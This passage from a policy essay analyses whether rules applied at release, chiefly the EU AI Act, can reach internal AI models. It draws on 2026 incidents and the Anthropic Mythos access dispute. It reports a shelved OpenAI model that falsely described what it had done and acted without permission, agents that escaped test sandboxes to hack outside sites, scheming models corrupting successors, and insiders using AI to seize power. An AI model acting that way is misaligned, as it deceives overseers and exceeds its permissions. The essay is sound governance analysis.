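The second threat path in Stix and colleagues' report can occur even if the model obeys its users, because the danger comes from the small group of people who control it. The path starts with an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve AI so fast that their abilities far exceed anything seen before. If the gains come from better software, the company needs no new data centres or unusual purchases, so competitors and governments may notice nothing. With an AI workforce that it could copy at will and that never stopped working, the company could outcompete ordinary firms in almost any industry. Regulators would struggle to keep up with the speed of its decisions, and employees could not restrain the management by threatening to strike, because the company would hardly need them.

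Stix and colleagues see two ways for this economic power to become political power. In the first, which nobody has to plan, a government comes to depend on the company's AI for strategic work, and influence passes to whoever controls it. In the second, an executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted access to the next model and use it for their own ends. The model could write persuasive material for them, identify the psychological weaknesses of people they want to influence, and organise complicated operations. A traditional coup needs many participants, any of whom may refuse or reveal the plan, but a group with a capable enough model would need far fewer.

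This path is more speculative than the first. It assumes that a company could make large advances in AI through software improvements alone, although AI experiments also use a lot of computing power. The point about accomplices does not depend on that assumption, because it also applies to much smaller abuses. An employee who wants to sabotage a rival or spy on users needs fewer accomplices if a model can do the work.

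The same point complicates the obvious precaution of limiting a powerful model to a small team. Fewer people could misuse the model, but fewer colleagues could notice if the team did. Country B in the four-model example would be in an even worse position. It could refuse such a company's other goods and services, but would first have to know that something was wrong.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and the limits of a rule at release

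OpenAI decided that GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra, was not fit to release and scrapped its launch on 28 September 2026, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, which relays reporting by the *Wall Street Journal*. OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October in ChatGPT and its coding product Codex. In internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes gave a false account of what it had or had not done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools or services when that could be unsafe.

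In *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, Rai (2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had improved in a way customers would like, as it was less prone to stop before finishing a task, a fault OpenAI calls "model laziness". Jain said it is hard to train an agent to push through obstacles while staying within its permissions. The internal model in the Hugging Face case, which OpenAI had also trained to be persistent, suggests how much can go wrong when an agent persists beyond its permissions.

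OpenAI did not discard the model. It planned to investigate the cause of the regression while it kept refining the underlying model, which could help shape later versions of GPT-6, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. Headlines about a cancellation, such as *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026), therefore refer only to the product launch. In November OpenAI brought another model, GPT-6.2 Sol, to part of ChatGPT, according to a MacRumors (2026) headline. It is unclear from the name whether this model builds on GPT-6.1 Astra.

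If Country B's rule had been in force when OpenAI was preparing GPT-6.1 Astra, the duty would never have begun, because OpenAI tested the model, disliked the results and offered it to nobody. People in B would have benefited from being spared an assistant that misreports its own actions. But a model that tries to use outside services when it shouldn't can also do so while OpenAI trains and tests it. In the example's terms, GPT-6.1 Astra was on its way to becoming Model 4 but stayed at the stage of Model 1, which the rule does not cover.

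A strict rule at release could lead companies to keep some models in-house, where the rule does not apply, because selling them would be harder. But the rule also gives a company that wants to sell a model a reason to correct its faults, which makes the model safer in-house too. The second effect is probably larger for OpenAI at present, because it earns money from selling access to its models. That effect would shrink if automated research became worth more than sales.

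B could also reach GPT-6.1 Astra indirectly, through a later model built from it. If the rule required sellers to disclose the earlier models a product was built from, along with their test results, OpenAI would have to hand over GPT-6.1 Astra's record when it sold the later model. B would get useful information about how the product came to behave as it does, but it would get it months late, and only if such a model went on sale.

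OpenAI's own decisions reached further into development than B's rule could. Digital Trends describes a separate case in which an agent got through a gap in the company's network restrictions. OpenAI stopped that training run and paused training, testing and other use of its most capable systems wherever these involved tools. This shows that a developer can halt work on a model long before release, and that the decision is the developer's. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets precautions according to a model's risks, is an internal policy (Fortune, 2026), and the company can change it. Jain said that OpenAI sets a particularly high bar for models it releases to users, which leaves open how high the bar is for a model that only its staff use.

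### The argument that most risk begins at release

A defender of import rules could accept all of this and still argue that regulation should apply at release, mainly because of the number of people involved. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra, with suitable tools and access, can find unknown security flaws in well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person directing each step. A company can vet its employees and log what they do, but it knows far less about its customers, a few of whom may want to attack a hospital or a power grid.

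OpenAI's launch precautions targeted this danger. The company limited the strongest cyber functions to trusted testers, Axios reported. It also commissioned outside tests of whether users could trick the model into ignoring its safeguards, and trained the model to refuse more requests from users the company had flagged as high-risk. Precautions like these matter most when people outside the company can use the model.

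Release is also a clearer point at which to regulate than any earlier one. Kwon and Casper criticize rules that start at market entry but accept that the alternatives are difficult. A model that runs experiments for its developer is being used and developed at the same time, so it is hard to draw a legal line between the two. A badly drawn line could burden legitimate research, including safety tests like those that kept GPT-6.1 Astra off the market. On this view, that episode was a success, because the developer found the fault through private experiments and no customer was exposed to it.

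The argument works well for misuse by customers. Someone who needs a model's help to design a weapon or plan a cyberattack cannot use it until they have access, so a safety test before release comes in time. The argument also works for faults that do damage mainly because many people rely on the same product, such as an assistant that falsely reports that it has finished a task. Other risks do not depend on customers.

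| Risk | What it requires | Does a rule at release come in time? |
|---|---|---|
| A customer misuses the model | Access for outsiders | Yes, where the model is on sale |
| The model breaks into outside systems by itself | A route to the internet | No |
| A scheming model corrupts its successors | A role in the developer's research | No |
| Employees or executives misuse the model | Access for a few insiders | No |
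| A thief copies the weights | One successful theft | Only if the theft happens after release |

Among the risks in the lower rows, scheming and the seizure of power are less certain, since the case for them rests largely on hypothetical examples. Break-ins by the model itself are better established, because several happened in 2026, although none was catastrophic. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how catastrophic risk divides between the periods before and after release, so the claim that most of it needs wide access remains a judgement.

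The weakest part of that judgement is the assumption that large-scale harm requires many people to have access. This was reasonable when each user typed requests and read the answers, but a developer can now run thousands of agents at once without any customers. The attack on Hugging Face did not require customers either.

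## The EU AI Act and models that are not on the market

The EU AI Act is the most developed import rule for AI. The European Commission, which enforces it for general-purpose models, says the Act's duties apply from the start of a model's training. Four members of the European Parliament, including the Act's lead negotiator, Brando Benifei, argue that it does not apply to research, testing or development. Both sides can find support in the text. The articles do not explicitly mention internal deployment, so whether the Act covers models that are not on the market depends on a few definitions that lawmakers wrote with products in mind.

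An EU regulation has binding articles and, before them, recitals that explain the law's aims. Courts use recitals to interpret the articles, but recitals create no duties of their own. Some of the AI Act's most important sentences about internal use are in its recitals.

### Models, systems and the Union market

The Act treats AI models and AI systems separately. A system is a model combined with an interface, tools and other software. ChatGPT, for example, is a system built around models such as GPT-6 Astra.

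Article 2(1)(a) sets out which providers the Act binds. A provider, roughly, is whoever develops a model or system and brings it to market, or brings a system into use, under its own name. For AI systems, the article covers both placing on the market and "putting into service" in the Union. For general-purpose models it mentions only placing on the market. Article 3 defines these terms:

- Placing on the market (Article 3(9)) means making a system or model available on the Union market for the first time.
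- Making available (Article 3(10)) means supplying it for distribution or use on the Union market "in the course of a commercial activity", for payment or free of charge.
- Putting into service (Article 3(11)) means supplying a system for its first use and its intended purpose, either to whoever will use it or for the provider's "own use in the Union".

A bank that builds and uses its own system to assess loan applicants has put that system into service, even if it never sells it. Lawmakers therefore considered in-house use of systems, but they included no equivalent rule for models.

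This gap matters because the Act's duties on catastrophic risk apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", its term for large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Commission's examples include chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, loss of control and cyber offence, according to AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026). The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP.

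The heaviest duties on systems apply to a list of high-risk uses, such as recruitment, credit checks, education, policing and critical infrastructure. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that a 2026 amendment postponed the start of these duties to 2 December 2027. An in-house assistant that writes code or runs AI experiments does not obviously fit that list. To apply the duties on catastrophic risk, a regulator must therefore show both that the Act covers the internal system and that the model inside it counts as placed on the market.

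### The exemptions for research and internal use

Article 2(6) exempts any model or system that a developer built "specifically" for scientific research and development and brought into use for that "sole purpose". Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development work on any model or system before it goes on the market or into service. Article 3(63) defines general-purpose models to exclude those used for research, development or prototyping before their market launch. Recital 97 adds that the duties on models should not apply when a provider uses its own model for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to supplying a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights.

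Under an exception in Article 2(8), testing in real-world conditions stays within the Act. The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather data on whether the system meets the Act's requirements. An agent's accidental escape from a test into a stranger's server is hard to describe as a trial of that kind, because OpenAI was trying to keep its agents inside a sandbox.

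According to Recital 25, the Act exempts research in order to support innovation, respect the freedom of science and avoid undermining research and development. These aims are sensible for most of the exempt work. A university group may train hundreds of small models for one paper and discard nearly all of them. Requiring the group to document and assess each one would stop much of the research and make hardly anyone safer, because nobody outside the group uses the models. In early research, the developer may also not yet know what a product will be for, and a product rule has little to assess without an intended purpose.

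Pistillo (2025) offers a further reason in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a legal memorandum from Apollo Research, which also produced Stix and colleagues' report on internal deployment. He suggests that scientific research may face lighter rules because it takes place under controlled conditions, which would limit the damage if something went wrong. This is his own inference from chemicals law.

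The reasoning is much weaker for frontier developers, whose controls failed repeatedly in 2026. Article 2(8) also sets no upper limit on size or capability, so it exempts the largest training run as well as a student's experiment.

### Pistillo's four arguments for covering internal use

Pistillo's memorandum, written for a Cambridge commentary on EU law and published before review, sets out four ways to bring internal deployment within the Act. Apollo Research has argued for closer oversight of internal deployment, but the memorandum also covers the objections in detail.

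Pistillo's best argument rests on the words "own use in the Union". Suppose a company in California builds an AI system for its staff and gives its Dublin employees access. The company has supplied the system for its own use in the Union and so has put it into service there. The Act does not define "supply", but Pistillo infers from other EU product rules that it means making something available. The definition of an AI system does not depend on whether its users work for the company. This is a strong reading of the rules on systems. The main uncertainty is how courts will interpret "in the Union", for example if the Dublin staff use the system through a server in the United States.

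To get from the system to the model inside it, Pistillo uses another sentence of Recital 97. If a provider builds its own model into its own system, and then sells that system or puts it into service, the model "should be considered to be placed on the market". The argument then runs as follows:

1. The models that frontier companies use in-house are mostly general-purpose models.
2. To be useful for work such as AI research, a model needs tools, data and permissions, which make it part of a system.
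3. When staff in the EU start to use that system, the company puts it into service in the Union.
4. Under Recital 97, the model then counts as placed on the market.
5. The duties on general-purpose models apply, including those on systemic risk if the model is capable enough.

Steps 1 and 2 describe how companies actually work and are hard to dispute. Step 3 is sound where there are users in the EU. The argument could fail at step 4. For models, Article 2(1)(a) mentions only placing on the market, and Article 3(63) excludes models that a developer is still using for research, development or prototyping. A company could argue that a recital cannot override either article. Pistillo accepts that principle elsewhere, when he rejects a reading of Recital 109 because it would depart from an article. He would have to answer that Recital 97 explains what "placing on the market" means and so contradicts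 neither article. That is a reasonable position, but a court could disagree.

The other obstacle to step 4 is the same recital's exemption for purely internal processes. It applies only if the process is not essential to the company's products and does not affect people's rights. A model that drafts memos for the legal department would probably qualify. It is much less clear that a model that writes most of a company's code or trains its next commercial model would qualify, because customers then receive products that depend on its work. The exemption is therefore hardest to claim for automated AI research, the use that worries Pistillo most. But the Act does not define "essential", and a company could reply that its engineers were able to build products without the model.

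Pistillo next argues for a broad reading of "placing on the market". Making a product available requires a "commercial activity", but this need not be a sale, since free products also count. The Commission's guide to EU product rules refers to goods provided in a business-related context, and another EU regulation, which Pistillo cites for comparison, includes use in a trader's own business. On this reading, a company that uses its own AI at work in the EU has placed it on the market. The Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models offer some support, because they list a model used for "internal processes" as an example of placing on the market.

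The guidelines are useful evidence of how the Commission will approach a case, but they do not bind courts. Their example also cannot mean that every internal use counts, because Recital 97 exempts some internal processes. Pistillo himself doubts that this reading respects the ordinary meaning of the words. It would also leave almost no difference between placing on the market and putting into service, although lawmakers used both terms. The argument is too strained to rely on as a general rule for all in-house AI.

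Article 2(1)(b) also applies the Act to deployers located in the Union, and a deployer is anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority. The Dublin office would qualify, and the text supports this reading well. But the reading achieves little, because the office would be responsible as a user of the system, and the duties to test the model and reduce systemic risk belong to whoever built it.

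Article 2(1)(c) has the widest geographic reach, covering providers and deployers outside the EU if "the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union". Pistillo imagines a foreign company that runs an AI research system entirely abroad and sends the results to its European staff, who use them in their work. The article would plausibly cover that system, but it does not mention general-purpose models. Recital 97 treats the underlying model as placed on the market only if the company has made the system available or put it into service, and Article 3(11) ties putting into service to use in the Union. It is hard to argue that emailing one research result to Europe places a model on the EU market.

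Under Recital 22, the Act's rule on output used in the Union concerns output intended for use there, so it does not seem to cover the break-ins of 2026. OpenAI's agents left thousands of messages on a German website, but OpenAI did not mean to send them there, and the website's moderator deleted them as spam.

### What counts as scientific research

A company could still rely on Article 2(6) by claiming that its internal model exists only for scientific research. Pistillo reads that exemption narrowly, because "specifically" and "sole" imply that the company built the model for science and uses it for nothing else. Under Recital 25, any other AI system used for research remains subject to the Act. A general-purpose model used both to write code and to run experiments would not qualify for the exemption.

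The harder case is a model that a company builds only to do AI research. The Act does not define scientific research, but Recital 25 contrasts it with "product-oriented" research. To separate the two, Pistillo borrows from the EU's chemicals regulation, REACH, which makes a similar distinction. Under REACH, scientific research takes place under controlled conditions and uses less than a tonne of the substance a year. Product-oriented research develops a product or improves its production, and can take place in a pilot plant or at full scale.

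Applied to AI, this would exempt laboratory work such as training a small model to misbehave so that researchers can study the fault, but not work to make the next commercial model more capable. This distinction fits the exemption's purpose and would class most automated AI research at frontier companies as product development.

The analogy is limited because AI has no equivalent of the one-tonne threshold. EU data protection law also supports the opposite view, since under its recitals scientific research should be interpreted broadly, to include technological development and privately funded work. A company would cite those recitals before a chemicals regulation.

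Pistillo also argues on policy grounds that if the Act covered internal systems but not those built on general-purpose models, it would regulate the less capable tools inside a company and exempt the most capable ones. That would be a strange result, but lawmakers may still have written the Act that way, because in 2024 they may not have expected a company's most powerful model to stay in-house.

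Andrš, writing in the law and security publication *Lawfare* in September 2026, warns companies not to assume that "what stays in-house stays out of scope". She is particularly concerned with AI systems that could build their own successors, because that work would often happen through internal deployment. She concludes only that unreleased models may fall under the Act. The Act's text supports about that much for a model that company staff use in Europe, and less for one still in testing. Even Pistillo, who wants broad coverage, says research and testing before internal deployment arguably fall outside the Act because of Article 2(8).

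### Duties that begin before release

Some duties clearly reach into development. They are easy to confuse with coverage of internal models, and Pistillo warns against doing so.

Article 52 requires a provider to notify the Commission when a model reaches the 10^25 FLOP threshold, or when it becomes known that it will. The notice is due without delay and within two weeks at most, according to *Navigating Generative AI Under the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). If a company trains a model with 10^27 FLOP at a steady rate over 100 days, it reaches the threshold at the end of the first day, and the two weeks run out on day 15, with 85 days of training left. Companies usually know before training starts that they will pass the threshold, because they reserve computing power in advance, so the notice could be due even earlier.

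The duty to notify the Commission under Article 52 is the earliest trigger in the Act, but it fits poorly with the Act's definitions. The duty falls on a provider, and a company becomes the provider of a general-purpose model by placing it on the market. Article 3(63) also excludes models in development. Article 52 makes sense only if it applies to a company that plans to sell the model in the EU. A company that plans never to sell there has a good argument that it owes no notice, and one that has not decided can give that as its reason for not notifying. If the model later went on sale, the Commission could object that it had not been notified. The notice only informs the Commission and gives it no power to approve or refuse the training run.

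Article 55 contains the main safety duties for models with systemic risk. Providers must test the models, including with simulated attacks, protect them and their hardware from cyber threats, and report serious incidents without undue delay. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from a model's development as well as its sale or use. According to Arnold & Porter's *Generally Speaking* (2025), the Commission considers all the duties on general-purpose models to apply throughout a model's lifecycle, which it defines as the large pre-training run and all later development and use.

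The Code of Practice for general-purpose models sets out procedures for meeting these duties. Independent experts drew it up, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, and signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the Act. Its safety chapter requires them to assess risks throughout a model's lifecycle, including before it goes on the market. They may "only proceed with the development", sale or use of a model if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. Read literally, this would oblige a signatory to stop a training run that had become too dangerous, although the company itself decides whether the risks are acceptable.

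The Code also covers some in-house activity. In their report on each model, signatories must describe how they use it to develop, oversee or evaluate other models, and outline how they plan to develop it over the next six months, including with the help of other AI. They must also consider the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk. For a model that is going to market, the Commission can therefore learn about automated research that a test of the final product would miss.

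Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the Code, according to Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Elon Musk's X signed only the safety chapter, and Meta did not sign. A company that has not signed must still comply with Article 55 and show in some other way that it does.

All of these duties apply only to models that the Act already covers. A company might train two identical models, intending to sell the first in the EU and keep the second for its engineers in California. The lifecycle duties would apply to the first from pre-training onwards but not to the second, although the second could escape from a test just as easily. The Commission can regulate the earlier stages of the first model's lifecycle only because the company plans to sell it in the EU.

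The Act may cover more unreleased models than it first appears to, because companies often train several versions from one pre-training run. If the lifecycle includes all later development, an unreleased version that shares its pre-training run with a product already sold in the EU is arguably a later stage of a covered model, so it would be covered without its own market launch. This would include the "helpful-only" version of a commercial model that staff use in-house. It might also include GPT-6.1 Astra if OpenAI built it on the same pre-trained model as GPT-6 Astra, though the name alone does not establish that. For versions of existing products, this argument seems stronger than any reading of "internal processes", but it fails for a model from a new pre-training run.

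### The four models under the Act

In the four-model example, let the EU be Country B.

| Model | Does the Act cover it? | Deciding text |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1, in training or testing abroad | Probably not, unless the firm intends to sell it in the EU | Articles 2(8) and 3(63) exclude development before launch |
| Model 2, with users in an EU office | Arguably yes | "Own use in the Union", together with Recital 97 |
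| Model 2, with users only abroad | Probably not | No supply in the Union; output used there might bring in the system, but hardly the model |
| Model 3, on sale only in A | No, with the same small exception for output | No supply on the Union market |
| Model 4, on sale in A and the EU | Yes | Article 2(1)(a), with duties that reach back to pre-training |

For Model 4, the Act works better than the simple import rule in the original example. B's rule began to apply six and a half months after training started, but the EU's duties reach back to pre-training, and the firm should have notified the Commission in the first weeks. If the model broke into a computer in the second month, the firm would already have had a duty to manage that risk. The Commission could still find the duty hard to enforce then, because a firm that abandoned the model could say it had never become its provider.

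The two variants of Model 2 show how artificial the Act's boundary can be. Their weights are identical, and so is the danger that an insider steals the weights or that the model corrupts its successor. Yet the Act might apply to one variant because some employees in Dublin can use it. The firm could avoid the Act by withdrawing their access, which would make nobody safer. But its European offices would then lose the model's help, and a firm with many researchers there might not accept that.

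### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties on general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has had the power to enforce them through its AI Office since 2 August 2026. The office can demand documents under Article 91 and evaluate a model itself under Article 92. If it finds a problem, it can require corrective measures and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU, according to Mondaq. It can also have a model withdrawn or recalled.

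Under Article 101, fines for model providers can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the limit for any company with a turnover above €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The higher fines of 7% or €35 million apply to prohibited uses of AI, such as social scoring.

The OpenAI and Anthropic incidents tested the new regime before it had fully started. On 31 July, Commission officials told reporters that both companies had informed them privately before the incidents became public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. This seems to conflict with Benifei's complaint that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face intrusion from a corporate blog, but the Commission could have been told before the blog post without anyone in Parliament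 knowing.

On 29 August the AI Office sent its first formal information requests, in two sets. One covered security, independent outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. The Commission did not name the recipients, but Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Some news reports describe all the requests as being about safety, but in Mondaq's more detailed account, the requests to the 30-plus companies were about copyright.

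Information requests are a preliminary step, and one of their subjects, monitoring after release, does not apply to unreleased models. The Commission could learn more about development from the questions on security and outside evaluation, such as how a company prevents a model from being stolen or escaping. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, called requests a necessary first step but not enough to enforce the Act, according to Soares (2026) in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*.

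The duty to report incidents has produced mixed results. OpenAI filed a report about the German wiki, but a Commission spokesperson confirmed that the company had filed none about RubyGems, a public library of software packages that its agents had reached in May after leaving their test environment. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, which first reported this, adds that the Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require a report. The Act's general definition covers deaths and serious injuries, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment. Unwanted posts on an old wiki fit this definition poorly, as would many early warnings of a much larger problem.

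Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face attack but that companies might not have to report future incidents. One difference could be that GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, took part in this attack. If only an internal model had carried it out, OpenAI could have argued that the reporting duty did not apply.

The AI Office has about 125 staff, which Benifei says is nowhere near enough to match the risks. Its most powerful sanction, withdrawing a model from the market, would achieve nothing if the model was never on the market. Providers can also sidestep it easily. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin told Soares that they "can say they have addressed the issues", or that they have shut one model down and are using another. OpenAI had already deactivated the prototype from the Hugging Face attack by the end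 of July.

Pandit would rather have regulators spell out the measures they can require, such as cutting a model off from the internet until its developer fixes a safety problem. Cutting off access would address the cause of the break-ins. The Commission could more easily demand this from OpenAI or Anthropic, which have signed the Code and promised to reassess risks after serious incidents, than from a company with no product in the EU. The company would still have to carry out the measure itself, since the Commission cannot send officials into a laboratory in California without American consent.

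### The Commission's position on unreleased models

The Commission has given two slightly different answers on whether the Act covers models still in testing. In September it told Soares that the duties cover a model's "entire lifecycle", from the start of the large pre-training run until the developer retires the model. This is a fair account of the duties for a model that will be placed on the market, but it does not address one that never will be.

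Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier went further in early October, saying that the Act can be "enforced against any provider, starting from the testing phase", if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans*. He was rejecting the claim by Benifei and three colleagues that the Act does not apply to "the research, testing or development phase". This appears to be the Commission's latest direct public answer. Virkkunen repeated the general point later that month, saying that the rules cover the life cycle of models, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

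Regnier's statement is easier to defend if "any provider" means any company that already has a covered model on the EU market. OpenAI and Anthropic would then be responsible for their tests because they are already providers. The Act attaches its duties to particular models, though, and Article 3(63) excludes prototypes from its definition of a general-purpose AI model. His condition about the internal market resembles the Act's definition of systemic risk, which refers to a significant impact on the Union market. But that definition describes a type of risk, not which models the Act covers.

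Even on the Commission's reading, enforcement would begin only after a loss of control had affected the EU. It could then lead to a fine, or an order to improve safeguards before the next test, but it would come too late to prevent the first break-in.

Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there is no clear consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to models in testing. He calls the Act "product legislation", built around market entry. The Court of Justice of the EU has final authority to interpret the Act, and a spokesman's statement does not bind it. A company that the Commission fined over an unreleased model would have strong reason to challenge the fine there.

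The Commission may soon have to take a position on whether the Act covers models that are not on the market. In mid-October it was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The article treated it as an open question whether the Act covers test models that escape. In late November the Commission was still questioning the two companies about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). A decision based on GPT-5.6 Sol or another commercial model would be safer in court, but it would leave the status of internal models unsettled.

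## Claude Mythos and what the threat of losing a market can obtain

Country B in the four-model example cannot order a firm in country A to secure its test computers, but it can make that a condition of selling Model 4 in B. If the condition covers the whole laboratory and the firm accepts it, Models 1 and 2 become safer too, although neither is on sale in B. This is the best reply to the claim that import rules do not reach risks that arise during development.

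The EU's dealings with Anthropic over Claude Mythos in 2026 are only a partial test of this reply, because the European Commission wanted access to a finished model and did not ask Anthropic to change how it built one. Still, the episode shows how much the authorities of a large market can get from a company when they badly want its product.

### The Brussels effect

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels effect" in 2012 for the way EU rules come to govern companies' conduct around the world without a treaty. A manufacturer that must meet strict rules in Europe often finds it cheaper to meet them everywhere than to make two versions of a product. Bradford argues that this happens when the market is large, the regulator is capable and its rules are strict. The rules must also apply to something that cannot easily move away, such as consumers rather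 than capital, and splitting production between markets must be expensive.

Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung applied the idea to AI in 2022, when the AI Act was still a draft. They tentatively concluded that parts of the Act would probably change products sold outside Europe, especially those of large American companies with high-risk systems, and that other governments would probably copy parts of it.

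A developer can easily give European users a stricter content filter than everyone else, but training a separate model for them would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. If the EU required better security during training, the benefit would therefore extend to every country where the model was sold. It would not extend to a different model that the developer trained for its own use, because that model would not be sold in Europe.

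### What the Commission asked for and what ENISA received

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it offered the model only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Members use the model to find and repair weaknesses in important software before attackers exploit them. The programme grew to roughly 200 organisations, but at first it included no EU institution. *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* (LaCasse) reports that in early May Anthropic declined to meet members of the European Parliament and staff of ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. On 6 May the head of the AI Office, Lucilla Sioli, told Parliament that talks with the company had not secured access.

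Commission officials flew to San Francisco at the end of the month to ask Anthropic to tell them more about what Mythos could do and to make it available to the EU, according to Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026).

The Commission could compel neither at that point, because its enforcement powers over model providers began only on 2 August, but it reminded Anthropic of that date. Its spokesman, Regnier, said in May that once those powers began, the Commission would make sure it got access if it needed it. Sioli said that Anthropic would then come under her office's jurisdiction to operate in the EU.

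Two months before that deadline, Anthropic offered to let ENISA join Project Glasswing. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reports that the company made the offer to the Commission in the days after the San Francisco meeting of 29 May. The approaching powers may have contributed to the offer. Competition may have contributed too, since George Osborne, who led the discussions for OpenAI, had written to the Commission in May to offer access to OpenAI's own cyber model. Anthropic has not explained its reasons, so outsiders cannot tell how much the threat mattered.

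The two sides then had to agree on how ENISA would use the model securely, but the American order of 12 June interrupted them. On 10 September the Commission confirmed that ENISA had Mythos 5 and was testing it. ENISA may use it only for defence, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) reports that neither ENISA nor the UK's AI Safety Institute got the newer Mythos 5.1. ENISA already had OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026).

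By September the AI Office could demand documents and evaluate models itself. Fable 5, a version of the same underlying model with stronger safeguards, had been on sale in Europe since 1 July, so the office had a good case for examining that model. But those powers are for checking whether a company obeys the Act. They do not entitle ENISA to use a model to look for vulnerabilities in European networks, which is the use Anthropic granted. Regnier credited "constructive engagement" and mentioned no legal demand. ENISA's access therefore seems to have been negotiated, though the new powers may have strengthened the Commission's bargaining position.

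ENISA began testing a Mythos model more than six months after Anthropic started using the first version in-house on 24 February. The reported terms do not let the agency see how Anthropic trains its models or uses them internally.

The Commission has learned more about development by asking questions. Commissioner Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that the largest companies had answered the AI Office's first requests, according to ECO's Portuguese report *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). On 6 November the office asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred, which took place in Europe and which models were responsible. These questions concern models in testing, and the companies have a commercial reason to answer them. The Commission can ask such questions through a simple request or a formal decision. *EU fordert Auskünfte von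 OpenAI und Anthropic*, on the German site Hardwareluxx, reports that the Commission had not disclosed which it used for its October letters to the two companies.

### The American order of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to trusted partners on 9 June. Three days later the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote to Amodei that both models were subject to export controls. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the company needed a licence to export them, re-export them or transfer them within the United States, and faced penalties if it did not comply. The order covered all foreign nationals, wherever they lived. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls it the first known US use of export controls on a specific frontier model.

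The government acted on a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the technique exposed only weaknesses that less capable models could also find. It had an interest in saying so, but it publicly named the models it had tested. The order secured a pause in the release in one evening. Axios reports that the administration had earlier asked Anthropic for a pause and failed to get one.

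The directive also cut off far more people than it named. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced that the company was disabling both models for all customers. Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time, so Americans lost access too. Older models such as Claude Opus 4.8 stayed on sale everywhere. Some early users also kept Mythos Preview, including the American companies Cisco and Dragos, according to The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order*. On 26 June the government let Mythos 5 return to a set of American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, about 100 of them according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored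 general access to Fable 5 the next day.

ENISA lost an offer of access rather than a working account. Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model* reports that an ENISA official said after the San Francisco meeting that the agency did not have active access. Some later reports, however, list ENISA among the users the order cut off.

The order barred Anthropic's foreign employees from using the models, and Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* reports that the company did block them. The order's reported terms did not stop American employees from using the models or training a successor. Anthropic wrote that it had suspended access "for all users" but did not specify whether that included its American staff, so it is unclear whether they kept using the models. Even the developer's own government, using its strongest trade power, closed the market for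 Models 3 and 4 but left Model 2 largely alone.

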